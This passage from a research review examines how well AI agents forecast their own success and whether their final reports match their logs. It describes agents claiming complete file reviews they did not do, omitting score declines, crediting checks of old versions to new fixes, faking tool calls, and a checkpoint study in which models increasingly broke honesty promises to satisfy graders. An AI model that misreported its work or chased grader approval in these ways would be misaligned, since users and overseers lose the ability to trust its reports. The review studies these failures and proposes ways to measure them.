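| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
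| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs first | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

When they could see the finished solution, all three models predicted more than twice as many successes as there were. During the work, confidence fell on 71% of the tasks for GPT and 97% for Claude. But the average forecasts for successful and failing runs stayed within five points of each other, so falling confidence was not a reliable sign that an agent was in trouble. Claude's confidence even fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points) than in failing ones (38 points). Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.64, but this figure is imprecise because Gemini solved only 22 tasks.

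Claude's forecasts show why lowering confidence doesn't by itself improve discrimination, the ability to tell runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. Its average forecast was 37 points too high before the work began and ten points too low three-quarters of the way through, so it became much more accurate on average. But AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If a model gives 80% to a run that will succeed and 80% to one that will fail, then later lowers both to 30%, its forecasts still don't distinguish the two. A user who wanted to stop failing runs early would have no better idea which ones to stop.

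Agents seem to regain confidence when they see a finished solution. In one example, an agent forecast a 45% chance of success before starting, because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it forecast 82%, but the solution failed. For all three models, forecasts made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary forecasts of finished work, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. The prompts also differed, and the one used during the work mentioned signs of confusion. This may have encouraged doubt, but it can't by itself explain why confidence kept falling as the work went on.

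### Looking for bugs first

Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to look for problems in the finished solution before making a forecast. On one task, the solution was a one-line change that failed. A model giving it an ordinary review put its chance of being correct at 85%. A model told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the required information, and put the chance at 25%.

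Across the 100 tasks, the instruction to search for bugs lowered the average forecast of success by 12 to 15 points. GPT's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount for solutions that worked (11 points) and solutions that didn't (12 points), so searching for bugs made it more cautious without making it better at telling the two apart. Applying a simple correction formula to its ordinary forecasts reduced the calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 points when it searched for bugs.

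The other two models lowered their forecasts more for bad solutions than for good ones. Gemini lowered them by 18 points for bad solutions and 5 for good ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. The instruction seems to have produced useful information for these two models, though neither difference was statistically significant. The instruction also more than doubled the cost of a review, from 23 to 52 cents.

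Among newer models, stricter reviewers are also not necessarily better at telling correct work from wrong work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested these models as reviewers of coding work. Claude Fable 5 accepted 93% of the wrong work and rejected 1% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra was far stricter and accepted only 40% of the wrong work, but it also rejected 58% of the correct work. Youden's J, a standard measure, is the share of correct work accepted minus the share of wrong work accepted, so a reviewer who decides at random scores 0. Fable 5 scored 0.05, Astra 0.01 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.15.

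### Training an agent on its outcomes

None of these models had special training for the forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used reinforcement learning to provide it. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and worked like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step it writes an action and its confidence, $c$, that this attempt will succeed.
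2. When an attempt ends, its outcome becomes the label for all of its steps. $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Each forecast earns a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$.
4. Training favours steps from attempts that succeeded and steps whose forecasts earned more than the average for that task.

If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward for a forecast is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c$ equals $p$. The agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating or by being too modest.

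Hathidara tried four versions of this reward. The calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, but much of that drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The rise in AUROC for the first three steps, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, is more informative. The agent solved about as many tasks as before.

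AUROC can rise because the agent has learned which tasks are hard or because it has learned to recognise when an attempt is going badly. To separate these causes, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Within a task, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable gain. So the trained agent was better at predicting from the first step which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling which attempts at a given task would fail.

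Noticing progress helps an agent tell which attempts at a task will succeed, not which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) makes the same distinction. A predictor that uses no information from the current attempt gives every attempt at a task the same score, so its AUROC within a task is exactly 0.5, however well it does across tasks.

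The one sign of something more came from TextWorld, another set of text games, where the same training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over whole attempts. It was unclear from a comparison run that rewarded only the correct format whether the forecast reward had caused the early gain.

### Counting steps

Hathidara also compared the agent's confidence with a rule that looks only at the number of steps taken so far and treats each additional step as a sign that success is less likely. Over whole attempts at the same task, the rule did better than the untrained models' stated confidence.

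| AUROC within a task, all steps | Stated confidence | Step count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.653 | 0.683 |

The rule works because failed attempts tend to last longer. Suppose an agent solves a task in 10 steps on one attempt and gives up after 50 on another. Every step after the 10th comes from the failed attempt, so if you pick one step at random from each, the step from the successful attempt will usually have the lower number. Ranking the steps by their number alone gives an AUROC of 0.90, and it would give the same score if the agent had made no progress in those 50 steps.

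An agent's confidence could therefore seem to track its progress when it only reflects how long the agent has been working. The step count can't give an early warning, though, because all attempts start at the same point, and its AUROC in the first three steps was 0.50. Hathidara also compared attempts at the same task and the same step, which removes any help from the count. The untrained models' confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger one, so it did reflect how an attempt was going, but only weakly.

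Other signals of uncertainty may also come too late to be useful. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several measures of uncertainty with five models on long research tasks. The measures predicted failure poorly until the agent was 80% to 90% of the way through, then improved sharply at completion. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubt halfway through did not mean the attempt would fail.

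### Do newer models do better?

Studies of models released since mid-2026 still find overconfidence, but they also find forecasts that improve as the agent works. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. The researchers made some actions fail, for example by causing the agent to drop what it was holding.

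Before starting, the models forecast almost complete success. They lowered these forecasts towards the real outcome as they worked, and all eight judged the outcome more accurately after the work than before it. Their calibration error fell from 14–55 points before the work to 9–35 points afterwards. Models could make some of this gain without any skill at noticing progress, because fewer things can still go wrong near the end of a task.

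Over the same period, the models' estimates of how much they had completed became less accurate. Late in the tasks, they overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. At the start, an estimate of zero is usually right, but later the model has to check which actions worked and whether earlier results still hold.

Yang and colleagues also asked the models after each action whether it had brought progress, no change or a step backwards. The models recognised real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed many setbacks. In one case, an agent dropped a piece of bread, saw that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, which was still visible on the floor. In all eight models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well for judgements of change than for judgements of how much was done. For Sonnet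 5.5, the AUROC was 0.64 for change and 0.86 for how much was done.

These mistakes also affected the forecasts. The models usually became more confident of final success after reporting progress, even when the report was false, though their confidence rose less after false reports. When a model falsely reported progress and also revised its forecast, the predicted share of the task completed rose by an average of 31 points, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points.

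Agents are also overconfident after working for much longer. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on some cases, and the researchers scored it on hidden ones. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the hidden score. All 14 models overestimated it, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges meant to contain the score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55% of the time.

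More preparation does not necessarily improve forecasts either. In *rTaste* (2026), six frontier models proposed small research experiments and forecast their results. Their forecasts were not measurably better than those the same models made when they saw only the original paper and the experimental plans, without the agents' reading and searching.

The agents in *OWE-Bench* were much better at comparing versions than at predicting scores. When Cole and colleagues used the forecasts to choose among eight attempts, they got 41% of the gain a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Within a run, the version an agent submitted scored on average less than two points below its best version. The agents resemble System A in the opening example, which was badly wrong about its level but right about the change. However, it helped that on most tasks the agents could measure each version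 on the cases they had been given.

Cole and colleagues had new runs of the same models continue 192 finished pieces of work for an hour each, once with a plain instruction to improve the work and once with an instruction to check every change against the original. Agents told to check their changes returned the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the plain instruction, but their average score was no higher. In 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse, the score on the visible cases stayed level or rose.

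## Do agents' final reports match what they did?

An agent that predicts too high a score may be making an honest mistake, because it hasn't seen the result. But a final report also covers what the agent has already done, including which files it read, which tests it ran and how they came out. These claims can usually be checked against the agent's log. If an agent writes that its new version passed every test, but the log shows that it ran only half of them, it has misreported its work, even if the new version is better.

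### Claiming to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents' final reports match what they did. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files. Three are code reviews, one is to plan a software team's work from its backlog, and one is to check mathematical proofs. Each collection fits in every model's context, and the agent is prompted to explain how it scoped its review.

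The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their developers' own coding software and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers checked each report in four steps:

1. They listed the lines of text that appear in only one file of the collection.
2. They searched the output of the agent's tool calls for those lines.
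3. They counted a file as opened if at least one of its lines appeared.
4. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the list of opened and unopened files and had it compare the list with the agent's report.

Comparing an agent's report with its log shows whether a claim is false without any guess about intent. If the log contains text from only 40 of 50 files and the agent writes that it read all 50, the claim is false whether the agent lied or lost count. The test is lenient, since an agent gets credit for reading a whole file after seeing one line.

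Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each collection to see what the agents missed.

| What the agent did | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
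|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. They missed more because they had read less, not because of the false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, but they had warned their readers.

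An agent that delegates to subagents, which work on parts of a task and send back their findings, may not know which files they opened, so it could misreport its coverage unintentionally. Smyth and colleagues credited the agent with those files. They also ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the other half. Subagents helped the models cover more files, but when a review was still incomplete, the models failed to disclose it 83% to 100% of the time. For the GPT models, the rate was at or near 100% without subagents too, so delegation can't explain their misleading reports.

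These percentages don't apply to agents' work in general, because they come from only five tasks. The researchers designed those tasks to demand thoroughness because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims. The method also needs a log that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from that incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

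### Reports from real projects

False claims are also common in ordinary software work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly sampled 500 sessions from a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. They took at most one work report from each session, 435 in all, and compared each with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful.

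By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. The developers had chosen to log their sessions and worked on public projects, so the rate may differ inside companies.

Yang and colleagues examined what kinds of claims go wrong using a separate set of 339 that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. A few claims fell into more than one category.

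| Kind of problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent said that a tool prints no completion message in a trial run, but the user's log contained one |
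| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent called its fix "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined an older version |

These shares describe errors that users noticed. Errors that are hard to spot are less likely to be included, so the shares may not match the mix in the random sample.

Many of the overstatements started from real work. In 56 of the 339 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated connection, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that it would start normally in the real program, but it hung there on the next attempt. The health-check example is even closer to a false report of improvement, because the agent attributed a measurement of the old version to the new one.

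The records available when an agent wrote its report often contained enough evidence to catch its errors. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the records from before it, and asked whether any claims were unfaithful. It flagged 59.7% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful. With guidance based on the four categories, it flagged 87.0%, and about nine in ten of its flags were correct. The researchers warn, however, that their labels may share some of the model's mistakes.

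### Success claimed and failure admitted

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports when they thought they had succeeded with their reports when they thought they had not. In this benchmark, a coding agent builds a new agent, adds features to an existing one or tries to raise an existing agent's score. The researchers checked 61 final reports from the building and score-raising tasks against the agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received.

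| | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

All nine contradictions fell on claims of completion, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they were equally likely to fall on any of the 61 reports. This makes an admission of failure more credible than a claim of success, though partly because a report that claims less contains less that the record could contradict. Because there were only 21 admissions, their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

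In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's final report omitted four declines in task scores that the agent had noted earlier, including a spreadsheet task that fell from 99 to 5. The agent's change had raised its average score on the development tasks from 72.8 to 76.5, but it lowered the average on new tasks from 55.8 to 40.6.

A report can also match the record and still be wrong about improvement. Across the 25 runs that raised scores, the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the development tasks but only 1.8 on new ones. In nine runs, the score rose on the development tasks but fell on the new ones. Wang and colleagues didn't penalize a report for such failures if it described only the development tests, because the agent had reported its evidence correctly.

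### Three reports of no improvement

Agents sometimes report that they failed to improve anything. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system that ran three times without human help after launch. In each run, one agent chose an open problem and wrote a program to score solutions. A second agent looked for flaws in that program, and others searched for a better solution. Another agent then checked the best result without seeing the scoring program, and a final one wrote the report. All three reports correctly said "no improvement", because each search had only tied the published record.

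The first report was correct because the second agent corrected the first. The problem was to find the largest set of codewords that can survive two lost symbols, and the first agent believed the record was 215 codewords. The second agent found a public solution with 223. Without that correction, the system could have rediscovered a known solution and announced it as a new record.

In the second run the score pointed the wrong way, and none of the checks caught it. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the task meant to give fewer comparisons a higher score, but it entered the ends of the range in the wrong order. For a solution with $x$ comparisons, the intended and actual scores were

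$$\text{intended} = \frac{186-x}{11}, \qquad \text{actual} = \frac{x-175}{11}.$$

| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The automatic validation tested whether the program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better solutions scored higher. The second agent read the scale as intended and scored the record at 0.545. The agent that wrote the report noticed that this differed from the actual 0.455 but didn't work out why.

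The report was still correct, because no search found a valid solution with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated it as worse and wrongly reported no improvement. An agent can therefore describe its evidence accurately and still reach a false conclusion if the measurement is faulty.

The system also had a separate process for improving its own instructions, which produced only one candidate change. The change raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944, which was within the noise, and left the score on the other set unchanged. The system rejected it because it doubled the cost. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself.

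In another project, the system's agents tried to build the smallest possible network that adds ten-digit numbers. They got the count down to one parameter by writing four others into the program as constants, which the scoring rule didn't count. But they disclosed this when asked what a reviewer might object to. Asking agents about weaknesses may therefore bring out facts that a report of success would leave out, though this is a single case.

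### Does training reward the appearance of success?

A likely cause of false reports is that training rewards them. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that did 80% of a task and admits it may get a lower reward than one that did 80% and claims to have finished. This makes little difference on easy tasks, since the agent can simply do the work, but it matters more on long or tedious tasks, where finishing takes more effort and falsely claiming to have finished doesn't. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI similarly attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful.

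Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested one part of this account, whether reinforcement learning makes models care more about what the grader wants. They used checkpoints from a training run of o3 that was meant to raise its abilities and included no safety training. The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint.
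2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. They fine-tuned the other copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

The two copies had the same training except for the invented preferences, so the difference between them shows how strongly the model follows the grader.

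| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint followed the grader much more closely. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader over users and developers as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied.

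However, Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises and coding choices, not the accuracy of final reports, and released models also go through safety training. Smyth and colleagues didn't test what caused the false claims they found. To test the cause, researchers could train copies of a model with graders that differ only in whether they have access to the log, then compare how often each copy falsely claims to have finished.

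Another possible explanation is that the model always completed its training tasks, so training never taught it to distinguish doing the work from reporting it done. The false claims would then appear only when the model was given harder tasks, even if the grader had been perfectly accurate. The remedy would be to train on tasks that the model can't finish.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which reduced its false claims. But the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Training on impossible tasks may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have completed.

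### Are false claims becoming rarer?

Developers now measure false claims of completion themselves and publish results in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives these rates of dishonest summaries:

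| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |

This is a very large fall, but other kinds of honesty haven't improved as steadily. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in records of coding work. When OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its next model, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover every kind of misalignment, so they don't show whether false claims of success also halved. OpenAI also says that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, so some of the drop could come from behaviour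 that the monitoring missed.

Results from ordinary use are less encouraging. Tang and colleagues analyzed real coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the misalignment, according to Yang and colleagues. Agents may be misreporting their work more often, or other kinds of misalignment may have become rarer.

Fable 5's results also show how much the rate of false reports depends on the test. It wrote dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases on Anthropic's test, but falsely claimed a complete review in 73.6% of its incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. The sessions in Anthropic's test contain visible failures, such as a failed test. An unopened file in OverclaimBench produces no error message, so the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. Anthropic's test therefore can't show whether an agent would admit to skipping half of the comparisons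 behind a claim of improvement.

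## How could a report of improvement be validated?

To test whether a model can accurately report its own improvement, an experimenter needs many versions of it, including some that got worse and some that did not change. If every version were better than the last, a model that always reported improvement would always be correct.

Nobody appears to have run such a test in full, but most of its parts exist. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats the measurement of change in a model like a laboratory scale. Before relying on a scale, you check that it gives the same reading for the same object twice, test it on known weights and find the smallest difference it can detect. Kaplan measured changes in behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, and rejects asking a model about its own changes because the answer comes from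 the parameters that changed. Applying the same checks to a model's reports about itself could show whether that objection is right.

### The procedure

1. Choose a task and a held-out test, and fix everything that affects the score, including whether the model reasons before it answers.
2. Build a series of versions, some better than the starting model, some worse and some unchanged.
3. Measure every version on the same questions.
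4. Give the versions neutral names. In a fresh conversation, ask each one to estimate its own score, and repeat this with several wordings.
5. In other fresh conversations, ask for direct comparisons between versions.
6. Compare the reported changes with the measured ones for direction, rank order and size.
7. Put the same questions to an outside model with the same evidence.

### Making versions with known changes

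Kaplan fine-tuned versions of two small open models on the same 6,000 medical questions, with the same amount of training, and varied only the share of harmful answers, from none to all. To test reports of ability, an experimenter could vary the share of wrong answers instead. Detecting only that it had trained on medicine would then give a model no information about whether the training helped. Training on correct answers may not improve performance, so the experimenter must use measured scores to determine which versions improved.

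Training two models on each mixture, with different random seeds, also helps. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) discusses how people could come to trust a model's statements about pain or desire. It recommends questioning many near-identical variants of a model. If two variants have the same abilities but describe themselves very differently, their descriptions deserve less weight. Similarly, two versions with equal scores should report about the same improvement.

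Comparing a model with an identical copy of itself shows how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan had 40 versions answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. On one group of questions, 2 of the 40 comparisons showed a significant difference, as expected from a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Copies are even more useful for testing self-reports, because any improvement a copy reports must be false.

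The settings matter because a change can appear in one but not another. Kaplan's main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can answer with or without reasoning first. With reasoning on, the model trained on advice that was 75% harmful behaved like the version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often. If ability can change in the same way, "Have you improved?" could have a different correct answer in each setting, so the question has to specify the setting.

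### Asking without giving the answer away

A version label can influence a judgement on its own. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts, one labelled as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, and then swapped the dates. With creative writing, GPT-4o chose the first text 16 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 71 points more often. Neither model mentioned the date in its explanations, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. These are older models, and the study tested dates on texts rather than version labels on model outputs, but the result is reason enough to hide version labels from the judge.

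An experimenter can isolate the effect of a label by presenting an identical copy of a model as "the new version". If the copy reports no improvement under a neutral name but a five-point improvement when called new, the label accounts for the five points. The experimenter could also label a worse version as new, to see whether the model's report follows the label or its actual ability.

Each question needs a fresh conversation because an earlier rating can influence a later one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4. Seven models gave lower scores on average in those runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. In a follow-up test, a warning to disregard the earlier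 score didn't reduce the effect. A model that can see its last self-rating may likewise adjust it slightly instead of making a new judgement.

To check whether the wording of a question affects the answer, Perez and Long suggest asking leading questions in both directions, which here would mean "You're better at this now, aren't you?" and "You're worse at this now, aren't you?" If a model agrees with both, its answers aren't evidence about its ability. But consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. In experiments by Blandfort and Pawar, models' descriptions of their own behaviour were stable when the researchers repeated the questions, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, but almost unrelated to what the models did.

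The experimenter must also decide what evidence to give the model. If the prompt contains no evidence, a direct question such as "Are you better at algebra than the model you were fine-tuned from?" tests what the model can tell from its own parameters. If the prompt contains answers from both versions, the same question tests whether the model can judge algebra. A model that judges the answers correctly may still be unable to detect its own improvement without them.

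Showing the answers does make one useful check possible. Suppose the old and new versions each rate both sets of answers out of 10, without knowing whose they are:

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by the old version | 7 | 8 |
| Rated by the new version | 5 | 6 |

If each version had rated only its own answers, the ratings would have fallen from 7 to 6, an apparent decline. The full table shows that both versions rate the new answers one point higher than the old ones, and that the new version is two points stricter. Psychologists call this kind of change in a rater's standards response shift. They can't have a person's earlier self rate the new answers, but a developer can do this with a model by running the old checkpoint again.

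### Scoring the reports

Direction, rank order and size can give very different impressions of the same reports. Take an invented system that reports on five versions:

| Version | Measured change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | +10 | +8 |
| Small gain | +3 | +6 |
| Identical copy | 0 | +5 |
| Small loss | −4 | +3 |
| Large loss | −12 | +1 |

The system gets the direction right only twice, because it reports an improvement every time. Yet it ranks all five versions correctly. A straight line fitted to the table explains both results:

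$$\text{reported change} \approx 4.8 + 0.33 \times \text{measured change}.$$

The system shrinks real differences to a third of their size, then adds about five points to each reported change. A developer who knew this could correct later reports. For example, a reported gain of three points would suggest a loss of about five. The correction would need testing on versions that weren't used to fit the line. It also requires a slope well above zero, so it wouldn't work for a system that reports a ten-point gain after every update.

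### How noisy is the yardstick?

All this assumes that the measured changes are right, but they come from a limited number of questions. Suppose the old version's true accuracy is 60% and the new version's is 63%, and each answers its own set of 500 questions. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{500}+\frac{0.63\times0.37}{500}} \approx 0.031,$$

or 3.1 percentage points. The noise is as large as the improvement. The better version would get the lower score about one time in six, and an experimenter who trusted the scores would then mark a correct report of improvement as wrong.

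Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed. With a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60\times0.40+0.63\times0.37)}{0.03^2}\approx 4{,}100$$

questions for each version. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple the number of questions. The same two numbers give Kaplan's rule that the smallest change a test can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. With 500 separate questions per version, that is about 8.6 points.

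Many published comparisons do not meet this standard. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Using the same questions for both versions makes the comparison much more precise. If one version happens to get an easy set of questions, its score rises for a reason unrelated to its ability. When both answer the same set, that luck affects both scores and mostly cancels. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. If $w$ is the share that only the new version gets right and $\ell$ is the share that only the old one does, then

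$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{w+\ell-(w-\ell)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose both versions answer the same questions, and the new version alone is right on 6.5% of them and the old version alone on 3.5%. The improvement is still three points, but the experimenter needs only about 860 questions.

That example assumes two very similar versions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's results. By that rule of thumb, detecting a rise from 60% to 63% takes about 2,100 shared questions, half as many as each version would need if the two were tested on separate sets.

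Asking each question several times can help further. In Miller's example of 198 questions with invented but plausible variances, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang compares two real training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Averaging each task's results over five neighbouring checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints with each other would instead require each one to answer every question several times.

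Related questions, such as several about the same passage, provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error. An experimenter who wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough can use the betting test described earlier.

A finding of no change also needs a margin. Suppose two versions answer the same 500 questions, and the measured change is half a point with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 90% interval runs from about −3.1 to +4.1 points. Kaplan would report only that the change is probably no larger than 4.1 points in either direction. This measurement can't disprove a model's report that it has improved by two points.

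Noise even limits the score that a perfect reporter could get. If the true changes in a series have a standard deviation of 3 points and the measurements have a standard error of 3.1, the highest correlation to expect between true and measured changes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{3^2+3.1^2}}\approx 0.70.$$

Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling, and they drop results that are too noisy to rank reliably. A correlation of 0.6 would be excellent here but mediocre if the ceiling were 0.95. Larger differences between versions raise the ceiling without more questions, so a first test should include some large gains and losses.

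### Why raw accuracy misleads

A high rate of correct reports doesn't show that a system can tell whether it has improved. Suppose 80 of 100 updates bring real gains, and the system says "improved" after 95% of those and 85% of the others. It correctly recognises 76 of the 80 gains and 3 of the 20 failures, so it is right 79% of the time. Saying "improved" after every update would be right 80% of the time.

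Its word is also worth very little. Before it says anything, the odds of a real gain are 4 to 1. When it says "improved", they become

$$4\times\frac{0.95}{0.85}\approx 4.5,$$

so the probability of a real gain rises only from 80% to about 82%. Compare it with a more cautious system:

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Says "improved" after a real gain | 95% | 75% |
| Says "improved" after any other update | 85% | 10% |
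| Right overall, if 80% of updates are gains | 79% | 78% |
| Right overall, if 50% of updates are gains | 55% | 82.5% |
| Probability of a real gain after it says "improved", if 80% are gains | 82% | 97% |

When most updates work, System D is right slightly less often, but its reports are much more informative. For the same reason, Zeng and colleagues subtracted the score of a simple rule when they tested models' predictions about themselves. A test of improvement reports could instead use equal numbers of updates that improved performance and updates that didn't, or report the two error rates separately. Interpreting a report in use still requires knowing the real proportion of gains. Gains are so common here that even when System D reports "not improved", a gain is still slightly more likely than not.

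The number of versions matters as well as the number of questions. About a dozen updates that improve performance and a dozen that don't would usually be enough to show that System D responds to real improvement. Showing the same for System C would take about 140 of each. A test with five checkpoints can therefore detect a severe failure or a clear success, but not a small amount of self-knowledge.

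### Ruling out other explanations

A system's report that it has improved can be right for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge, so the most important control is an outside model that receives the same evidence, such as the training data and a sample of old and new answers. If the outside model estimates the improvement equally well, the self-report may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the system has privileged access to its own improvement. When Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison for behaviour, the outside model did better.

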